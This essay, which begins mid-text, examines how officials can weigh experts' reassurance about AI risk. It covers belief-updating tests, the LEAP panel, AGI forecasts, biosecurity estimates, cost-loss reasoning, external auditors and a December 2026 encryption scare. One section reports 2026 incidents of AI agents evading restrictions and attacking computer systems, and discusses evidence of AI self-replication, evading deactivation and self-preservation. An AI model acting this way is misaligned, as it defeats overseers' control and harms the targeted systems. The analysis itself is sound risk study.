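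The horizon that matters also depends on the danger. A manager who wants to hand over a research project needs a model that nearly always succeeds, but an attacker who can try repeatedly, and can tell at once when an attempt has worked, can use a much less reliable one. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88%. Naam's low figures at 80% are therefore reassuring about the research project but offer little reassurance about attacks on computer networks.

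### When a good reason is missing, or wrong

Some people forecast well without being able to explain how, like the nurses who sensed infections in newborns. A group's median forecast often has no single reason behind it either, because the members reached their answers in different ways. An official who ignored every forecast without a stated mechanism would discard some of the most accurate ones. To judge these forecasts, the official has to rely more on the track record.

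The opposite mistake is to trust a fluent explanation too much. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat to calculate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. He could explain every step, and many geologists who thought the Earth must be older could not say what was wrong with his physics. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin had left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem. The best warning at the time was that the rocks seemed to have taken far longer to form than his calculation allowed.

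## Does the expert's view move with the evidence?

A reason that nobody can fault may still be wrong, as Kelvin's was, so it also matters how experts respond to new evidence. An expert who gives the same reassurance before and after important news may never have been relying on the evidence. Constantly changing one's mind isn't a good sign either. Probability theory limits how a reasonable person's forecasts can move, and officials who know little about AI can still check whether an expert's forecasts stay within some of those limits.

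A forecast should equal the average of the forecasts the forecaster might give later, weighted by how likely each one is. This rule limited how far the sceptics could expect to move, and it applies to every forecaster. If an adviser puts a danger at 10% but expects to put it at 20% by the end of the year, they should say 20% now. Advisers can reasonably expect to change their minds, but not to move in a particular direction on average.

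An expert who would be reassured when AI systems fail a test should be more worried when they pass. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of dangerous AI within ten years and would lower it to 15% if AI systems failed a certain test. If the expert thinks the systems are equally likely to pass or fail, a pass must raise the estimate to 25%. If the expert gives them only a 10% chance of passing, a pass must raise it to 65%, because 90% of 15 plus 10% of 65 is 20. The more confidently the expert predicted failure, the more a pass should raise the estimate.

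### A test for stubbornness and overreaction

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned the rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability, which is highest when *p* is 50% and zero when *p* is 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once the truth is known, so the average movement by then should equal the initial uncertainty.

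Their example uses two coin tosses, and the same numbers apply to a disaster that happens only if two safeguards both fail, each with an even chance of failing. The forecast starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first safeguard holds, the forecast drops to 0% and the movement is 0.0625. If it fails, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, as the theorem requires.

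Experts who respond differently to the first safeguard get different averages:

| Response to the first safeguard | Forecast if it holds | Forecast if it fails | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 50% | 0.188 |
| Too weak | 12.5% | 37.5% | 0.156 |
| Too strong | 0% | 75% | 0.313 |
| None | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |

Stubborn experts change their views too little, and experts who overreact change them too much. But an expert who ignores the first safeguard still passes the test, because 25% was the right base rate. Only a measure of resolution would reveal the problem.

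The test also needs many forecasts, because the equality holds only on average. In the example, no single sequence of events produces a movement of 0.1875. A single forecast can fail by moving too much, but only with very large swings. Starting from 50%, about nine swings of 50 percentage points would be enough to reject it with 95% confidence. Too little movement is never enough to reject a single forecast. For example, someone who sees an even chance of an accident over the next hundred days, and then sees no accident, can reasonably lower their estimate to zero in tiny steps, with a total movement of about 0.003.

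Augenblick and Rabin advise using the test only on sets of forecasts with a total movement of at least 3. A dozen forecasts that start at 50% should provide that much, but an official would need about 3,000 forecasts that start at 0.1%. The test is therefore no help with estimates of human extinction and can only show how an expert handles more ordinary questions.

When the two economists applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that the forecasts moved about 20% too much. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting habit. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial market data, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The same expert might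 therefore overreact to every new AI model and underreact to the rare result that should change their overall view.

### Nine months on the LEAP panel

The best evidence of how experts revise their views on AI comes from asking the same people the same question twice. LEAP's organisers asked panelists in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how much AI would affect society by 2040. The question used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, as a technology of the decade, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

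The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Following the same people matters because a panel's average can change just because different people answered.

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the groups. Months of paid debate about catastrophe in 2022 produced no comparable convergence, though expected impact is a less contentious subject. In the same survey, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than experts for AGI (2047 against 2050) and for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time (2028 against 2030). These dates are some evidence against the view that superforecasters are attached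 to the status quo.

Individuals agreed less than the averages suggest. After nine months of the same news, about 74% of participants had stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% had risen and 11% had fallen by more than one level. Those who moved further may have noticed different things, or answered a vague question less carefully the second time.

These revisions don't show whether the panel was too stubborn. A version of Augenblick and Rabin's test works for a scale with several levels, but 264 people reacting to the same nine months provide far less evidence than 264 people reacting to different events would. A reasonable panel's averages would rise once if AI had done better than the panel expected. If the averages keep rising over several surveys, the panelists will probably have been underreacting, since they could have predicted the next rise.

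### Why AGI dates moved back and forth

Public forecasts of AGI have changed direction twice since 2023. Among well-known forecasters who have published more than one estimate, most brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 many pushed them back, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though Todd brought his forward. All those who revised their dates between January and April 2026 brought them forward. Their definitions of AGI vary, and some changed definitions between forecasts, so the direction of their revisions is more reliable than the dates.

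The dates alone can't establish whether a forecaster who moves back and forth is overreacting. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person could produce even a very erratic series of expected values if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. A two-year shift is large for someone who was sure that AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2031, but trivial for someone whose range ran to 2100. To apply the test, an official would also need to know how wide each forecaster's range was.

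A forecast date can also slip without the forecaster having made a mistake. Someone who gives AGI a constant 10% chance of arriving each year will always put the even-odds date six or seven years away, so the date moves back a year for each year without AGI. The probability of AGI by a fixed deadline, such as the end of 2030, is easier to judge. It should fall as time passes without AGI, but it would jump to 100% if AGI arrived, and the chance of that jump offsets the falls, so the probability should not drift on average.

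The unanimous shift in early 2026 may also reflect fewer independent judgments than it seems to, because the forecasters had seen the same new models and many of them read one another's work.

### A threshold that AI had already crossed

Some reassurance depends on a condition, and an official who remembers only the number may not notice when the condition fails. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

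Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. By the experts' own estimates, the reassuring 0.3% figure was already out of date when the study appeared. The two figures also imply that the experts thought early success unlikely. Someone who held both could have given AI at most a 20% chance of matching the virologists by early 2026, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

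Other estimates in the study depended on safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An official relying on the 0.4% figure would need to check that both safeguards existed.

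The institute doesn't seem to have published a follow-up asking the same experts whether they now believed 1.5%. It did survey a different panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had matched the virologists, and their median was again 0.3%. This doesn't prove that experts ignored o3's result, because the people were different and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

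The new panel then received better evidence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others had only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

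Of the 65 forecasters who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain every change.

The laboratory trial measured something closer to the danger than the written test did, and it could have gone the other way, as most forecasters expected. The experts' lower estimate is therefore a reasonable response to evidence about the models of mid-2025, although a critic could complain that they had named the written test as the warning sign and turned to the trial once AI had passed it. They also put the median risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found AI making novices five times as likely to succeed, which commits them to a higher estimate if newer models do better.

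### Did the incidents of 2026 count?

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change the minds of the sceptics in the 2023 project. In 2026, developers and evaluators reported several cases of AI agents evading restrictions and attacking computer systems outside their tests. These real events seem to be the kind of evidence the sceptics had asked for.

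However, the sceptics had answered more specific questions, and the incidents look less decisive on those. The table uses medians from Rosenberg and colleagues, where the sceptics' median was about 0.12% at the end of the project.

| Evidence by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of seeing it | Their estimate of catastrophe if they did | Did the 2026 incidents supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild" | 1% | 1% | No public finding of all three |
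| Developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | Not clearly |
| Two AI disasters kill large and increasing numbers of people | 0.25% | 1.3% | No |
| Four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing goals such as self-preservation or gaining resources | 14% | 0.15% | Similar behaviour, but not in this form |

The incidents most resemble the evidence in the bottom row, which the sceptics had expected to change their estimates little. A sceptic whose estimate has barely changed since 2023 may therefore be responding as they said they would. But the sceptics' predictions of their own responses were not very stable. On a ten-minute version of the question about METR, the median sceptic's estimate after a "yes" was 0.25%, compared with 1% on the version that took an hour.

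An event that falls short of a crux can still be evidence. If the incidents raised a sceptic's estimate of the chance that METR would report its finding by 2030 from 1% to 10%, their estimated probability of catastrophe should rise at once from about 0.11% to 0.19%, before any official finding.

An event can be a reason to update a forecast even if it doesn't count when the forecast is scored. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and superforecaster on the LEAP panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this as a "yes" because the models had already been released. That was fair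 to the forecasters, but the order should still have made them more confident that a government would restrict a release.

Nobody appears to have published a new survey of the 22 people from 2023, so any claim about whether the incidents persuaded them is a guess. The LEAP survey can't answer that question, because it involved a different panel and ended before the most serious incidents became public, but it does provide a baseline for measuring the incidents' effect on expert opinion. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly. If the institute repeats the survey, it will need to find out whether experts have changed their minds about how dangerous each scenario is or only about which scenario they are in.

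### Revisions and moved goalposts

An expert moves the goalposts by naming a test, seeing AI pass it, and then demanding a harder one while keeping the same forecast. Replacing a test can be fair, because a test can turn out to measure the wrong thing. But an expert who decides this after AI passes should also stop treating its earlier failures on that test as reassuring.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, created the ARC test in 2019 to measure how well a system solves visual puzzles unlike any it has seen. Language models did badly on it for years, which Chollet saw as evidence that they mostly relied on memorised patterns. In June 2024 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a model that scored 80% within a year would be AGI. Chollet replied that it quite possibly would, but that he wanted to see a model do it after learning only basic knowledge.

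That December, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% within the test's computing limit and 88% with far more computing power. It had trained on some of the public puzzles, so it did not meet Chollet's condition. He still wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks as earlier GPT models could not, and that people would have to rethink what AI was capable of. In 2025 he said that his estimate of the time until AGI had fallen from about ten years to five. That change, and the fact that he had stated his condition about training before he saw the result, are reasons to doubt that his organisation was moving the goalposts when it released a harder version of the test.

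Marcus made a narrower revision. In April 2025 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that reports of language models mastering mathematics were greatly exaggerated, citing a study in which leading models scored below 5% on US olympiad problems. In July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the international olympiad. Davis and Marcus called this impressive, but asked how the systems worked and whether the skill would carry over to other subjects. Those were sensible questions, and success in mathematics doesn't show that AI is reliable elsewhere. But anyone who thought less of AI's ability to reason because of the poor scores in April should have thought more of it after the gold-medal results.

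Marcus has also agreed to some tests he can't easily change. In a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, he named ten tasks, including turning ordinary written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. The bet commits Marcus to a definition of success and a deadline, but it shows little about how unlikely he considers success, because the odds favour him unless he thinks AI has more than a 91% chance of succeeding.

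Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts in both directions and published their reasons. In 2025 they moved their dates later. They moved them earlier in the first months of 2026, and slightly earlier again that summer. They also stopped basing their forecasts mainly on METR's time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. They now give the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and some weight to time horizons and company revenue.

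Changing methods partway through can hide a failed forecast, but Kokotajlo and Lifland kept grading *AI 2027*. They said their largest error was about public concern over AI, though they wondered whether they had measured it with a poor survey question. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because estimates based on time horizons, programming speed and revenue gave nearly the same date. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had made the estimates, because he chose the inputs for all three and the team admits that its existing views may have influenced its choices.

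The change most likely to cause trouble later is the team's clarification of what it is forecasting. The team had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members had assumed they did not. It now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically possible. This is a legitimate thing to forecast, but if the predicted AI doesn't arrive on time, the forecasters could blame regulation or a company's decision to pause. An official who wants to hold them to a date needs a second forecast that includes the chance of a slowdown.

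## How can an official test reassurance before acting on it?

Officials usually consult experts because they have something to decide, such as whether to pay for a precaution. That seldom requires an exact probability. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the danger is real. If the chance of danger is *p*, going without the precaution costs *p* × *L* on average, so the precaution is worth its price when:

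*p* > *C*/*L*

Under what meteorologists call the cost-loss rule, an official should pay for protection when the chance of danger is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose a ministry can spend £5 million to prevent a loss of £1 billion, which makes the threshold 0.5%. If the chance of danger is 2%, the ministry should pay. Reassurance from an expert who nearly always reassures lowers the chance only to 1.6%, so the ministry should still pay. Reassurance from an expert who can tell dangerous cases from safe ones lowers it to 0.23%, so the ministry doesn't need to pay.

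| What the ministry does | Average cost per case |
|---|---|
| Never takes the precaution | £20 million |
| Follows the expert who nearly always reassures | £16.1 million |
| Always takes the precaution | £5 million |
| Follows the expert who can tell cases apart | £2.6 million |

If the ministry followed the expert who nearly always reassures, it would lose three times as much as if it ignored all advice and paid every time. The better expert's opinion is worth up to £2.4 million a case.

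If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 1%. If it cost £100 million, the threshold would be 10%, and the ministry would take the precaution only after a warning. A warning from either expert would be enough, because it raises the chance of danger above 15%. An expert's opinion can change the decision only if it goes against what the official would otherwise do, so reassurance can change it only when the official would otherwise act.

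### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using numbers like these for the largest AI risks. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases or with a well-tested theory. Insurers have past cases for car accidents, and astronomers have a well-tested theory for asteroids. Nobody has either for human extinction caused by AI. That leaves only personal judgment, and nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at judging such rare events.

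The cost-loss rule partly meets this objection, because an official needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the threshold. The two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%. Both would take a precaution with a threshold of 0.05%, and neither would take one with a threshold of 30%. An official who turns down a precaution without naming a probability is still acting as if the probability were below the threshold.

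Between 0.12% and 20%, though, the official would have to know which camp was right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full. The rule also fails if the loss is enormous. A one in 100,000 chance of losing $100 trillion would justify spending $1 billion, and people can imagine many such risks. Two opposite policies might also both pass the test. Restricting access to powerful AI models could keep them from criminals, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would also concentrate power and weaken society's defences. An official has to include such harms in *C*.

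People also disagree about how much evidence governments should demand before acting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper recommends that governments begin with policies that produce evidence, such as incident reporting, outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers. These policies cost less than restrictions on AI itself, so they pass the cost-loss test at much lower probabilities of harm. They still cost something, and a company may reasonably ask what decision a new report would affect.

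False alarms can also do harm. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can paralyse, for every 100,000 people who received it. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the health secretary, criticised the government for committing to make the vaccine and to inject it in a single decision. Stockpiling the vaccine would have prepared the country for an epidemic without exposing anyone to side effects.

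### Asking before the meeting

President Gerald Ford tried to find out whether his experts disagreed. At a White House meeting in March 1976, he asked for a show of hands, and everyone supported mass vaccination. He then offered to meet privately with anyone who had doubts, but nobody came. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, experts' private estimates of the chance of an epidemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%. Ford could have learned this by asking each of them to write down a number before the meeting.

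Written estimates also prevent the second adviser from echoing the first. Once the official has them, the experts can discuss why they differ and then give revised estimates, again in private. The official should keep both sets. If the range narrows, a good argument may have persuaded the experts, or they may have deferred to the most senior person because that person spoke first. Their written reasons should help show which.

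Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to decide whose estimates should count most. Each expert answers about ten test questions from their own field, to which the organiser knows the answers and the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. Cooke measures how far an expert departs from this pattern with:

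2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

*N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in each range, *p* is the share that should have, and Σ means adding up over the four ranges. A standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom) converts the result into the expert's calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

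Suppose one true value falls below an expert's lowest number, four fall in one middle range, five fall in the other, and none falls above the highest number. This expert's calibration score is 0.68. An overconfident colleague, with three values below the lowest number, two in each middle range and three above the highest, scores 0.002. Cooke multiplies calibration by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that nobody can score well by giving uselessly wide ones. If the two experts' ranges were equally narrow, the first would count nearly 400 times as much as the second, or the second would count for nothing if the 0.002 fell below Cooke's cut-off for calibration.

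The volcanologist Willy Aspinall used Cooke's method to advise the authorities on Montserrat, a Caribbean island whose volcano began erupting in 1995. In 2017 Cooke and Abigail Colson examined 33 later studies on various subjects and found that weighting experts by their test answers usually beat weighting them equally, even on questions not used to set the weights. An organiser could test AI experts on results that an evaluator has obtained but not yet published. Such questions would be a good test for forecasts of AI capabilities, but a poor one for forecasts of how governments or criminals will respond.

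An official can also ask what would change an expert's mind. During the swine flu episode, Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's vaccine committee, asked what new information would justify storing the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. His colleagues didn't pursue the question, but Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later recommended that decision-makers in general ask questions like his.

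An official can make reassurance easier to check by asking the expert for a probability and how a specific finding would change it. An expert might write, "I put the danger at 2% today. If an outside evaluator finds the dangerous ability by June 30, I will say 10%, and if not, 1.5%." Today's estimate should equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their likelihood, so this expert must think the finding has about a 6% chance. The official can ask whether 6% is reasonable, and can hold the expert to the 10% if the evaluator finds the ability.

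### How the wording changes the answer

Words such as "remote" hide disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

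Asking for numbers helps, but the form of the question can greatly change the answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in 2023 for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the answer as "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events such as lightning strikes, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

AI researchers are more consistent than that, but not by as much as an official might hope. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the typical researcher gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation might involve more than its tasks, but that probably doesn't justify a 69-year gap. The survey also asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction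 or permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Another group was asked how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. A disaster can't be more likely to happen from one cause than from any cause, so the wording, or chance differences between the groups, must explain the higher figure.

LEAP, the institute's panel, offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in a question about AI progress by the end of 2030. Critics complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since in it AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours. Someone who expected less had no slower option to choose. One of the researchers replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" included anything slower. On software, the slow scenario now looks less ambitious than its critics thought, since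 METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. But the range of options can still suggest to people what a normal answer is.

The more serious problem was that experts estimated what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was. Their average answer for rapid progress was 23%. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20%. So would an expert who sees a 20% chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. The institute presented the answers as probabilities, then corrected its report in December 2025 after critics pointed out the error.

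An official can guard against these effects by asking for the same estimate in two forms. If an expert answers "5%" in one form and "1 in a million" in the other, the official should show the expert both answers and ask which one they would keep. An expert who can't choose probably has no stable estimate, which is useful to know before spending money based on either answer.

### Can AI provide the baseline?

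An official can now also ask AI forecasters, which cost little and can answer the same question repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports July 2026 results from the institute's test of AI forecasting. Several systems scored too close to superforecasters for the data to show which were more accurate. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

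This supports rough equality more than superiority. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections therefore still stands, though by a smaller margin than before.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already urged caution in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, its response to a LEAP survey from February 2026. The median superforecaster in that survey expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. The company noted that superforecasters were still well ahead on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgment about one-off events. But in July, Cassi's system passed them on those questions.

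Good Judgment's other objections have held up better. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for difficulty when it compares them. The institute accepts that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. With many systems competing, one may also beat the superforecasters by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would. Most of the questions resolved so far were short-range and rich in data, unlike a question about whether AI will cause a disaster by 2040.

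An official can use an AI forecast as a baseline that an expert has to improve on. If the expert gives the same estimate and no further reason for it, the official has learned little from the expert. If the estimates differ, the official can ask what information the expert has that the AI lacked. Agreement among several AI systems is weak evidence, because their developers trained them on much of the same text. On questions about AI risk, the developers also have a stake in the answer.

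### Who checks the company's claims?

An outside auditor might see a company's unpublished test results, which forecasters and AI systems cannot. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they have until December 31 to hire the auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

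A clean audit should reassure an official more if the auditor was likely to catch a real danger. Suppose the chance of danger is 2% and the auditor wrongly objects in 5% of safe cases. If the auditor would catch half of the real dangers, a clean report lowers the chance to 1.1%, which is still above the ministry's 0.5% threshold. If the auditor would catch four out of five, the chance falls to 0.43%, and the ministry could skip the precaution.

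Who hires the auditor matters too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which the regulator assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear which mattered most. A smokestack is also easier to measure than an AI model, but AI companies will be hiring their own auditors, as the factories did.

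An auditor also needs permission to publish. METR examined Anthropic's internal data without taking payment, yet Anthropic could remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. Before relying on an audit, an official should find out what the auditor saw, what the company could remove, and whether the auditor may say that something is missing.

### No immediate threat: the encryption case

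The encryption scare of December 2026 shows how these checks work when the evidence is secret. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses their researchers had found in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency.

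OpenAI and Anthropic ruled out little by saying their nonpublic cryptography research presents no "immediate threat". They didn't say what period "immediate" covers, or whether governments and companies face a greater threat than the public does. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither company nor the US government has revealed which algorithms are affected, or whether the discoveries weaken or completely break them. The American agencies ruled out even less, because they denied only an "immediate *and* widespread" threat, which leaves room for an immediate threat to a few targets.

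An assurance that nobody can break current encryption today may be true, but data encrypted today may still be exposed later. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Suppose a hospital has to keep its records private for 20 years and moves to the new encryption at the end of 2030, Britain's deadline for the highest-priority systems. Records that someone copies just before the move will stay private for that long only if nobody can break the old encryption until the end of 2050. Moving in mid-2027 would protect another three and a half years of records with the new encryption.

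**Interests.** The companies had reasons to calm people. A panic might have encouraged limits on AI research into cryptography, which they opposed, and the US government had consulted closely with them on what to disclose. They also had reason to sound alarming, since breaking encryption is impressive for an AI model. Because these interests conflict, they don't help much in deciding whether the statement is true.

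An official can check the source's track record. Anthropic had reported weaknesses in cryptography twice before. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The company wrote that these did "not currently affect any production systems". On November 30 it published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of several post-quantum standards, and again said there were no practical consequences for existing systems.

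Two earlier reassurances are too few to measure Anthropic's accuracy, but an official can compare their wording with the December statement. That statement did not repeat that systems in use were unaffected, and it acknowledged weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". A company that reassured automatically would probably have used the same words all three times. The change makes the narrower December claim somewhat more credible, but it also makes the missing assurance about systems in use worrying.

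**Stated reasons.** The reassurance about Anthropic's lattice results was well supported. Anthropic gave the results to outside cryptographers two weeks before publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new attack gains its advantage as one dimension of the problem grows, but the NIST standards fix that dimension at 256. Against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

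| | Lattice attack (November) | Undisclosed weaknesses (December) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms affected | Module lattices, including those in NIST standards | Secret |
| Why nobody can use the attack now | It needs an impossible amount of quantum computing | No public reason |
| Outside checks | CIRG and NIST, with published conclusions | American and British agencies, in secret |
| What would make it dangerous | An improvement that cuts the cost of attacking real systems | Unknown |

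Along with its reassurance, CIRG told readers where to look for trouble. It expected researchers to improve the lattice attack soon, and recommended using the strongest versions of the standards and combining different kinds of encryption.

The December statement contains no comparable reason. The attack might need too much computing power, or a quantum computer that doesn't exist yet. It might also be practical already, with only secrecy preventing its use. In that case the reassurance would last only until someone else found the attack, and the companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". If five other teams each had an independent 10% chance of finding such an attack within a year, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them would find one. The companies say they found weaknesses separately, but they don't say whether these were the same ones. If they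 were, a third discovery is more likely.

An official can check whether reassurance has been independently confirmed. Britain's reassurance was not fully independent, since its agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans. Martin reports that the agency's technology chief, Whitehouse, also declined to say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

Outside experts had even less information. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. That was true as far as they knew, but the companies and governments were withholding the evidence, so the experts would have seen none in public even if AI had cracked it.

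The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* collects December 3 comments from two British academics. Vladi Sassone of the University of Southampton said that, on current understanding, the weaknesses were theoretical and had no practical use because of cost and technology. Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London listed three possible explanations: a new attack that runs on ordinary computers, a better attack for quantum computers, or better quantum error correction. He said that no public information made any of them more or less plausible. Unless Sassone had seen something that Postlethwaite hadn't, an official should give more weight to Postlethwaite's answer, because it separates what outsiders knew from what they were guessing.

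The same standard applies to the alarm. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common form of encryption, were probably broken or much weaker than thought. The NSA had told operators of sensitive networks to remove several methods. But as Matishak and Martin note, those methods already lacked approval for such networks, and the NSA didn't say anyone had broken them. The agency might have published much the same list to restate its existing rules, so the list is weaker evidence than it first appears.

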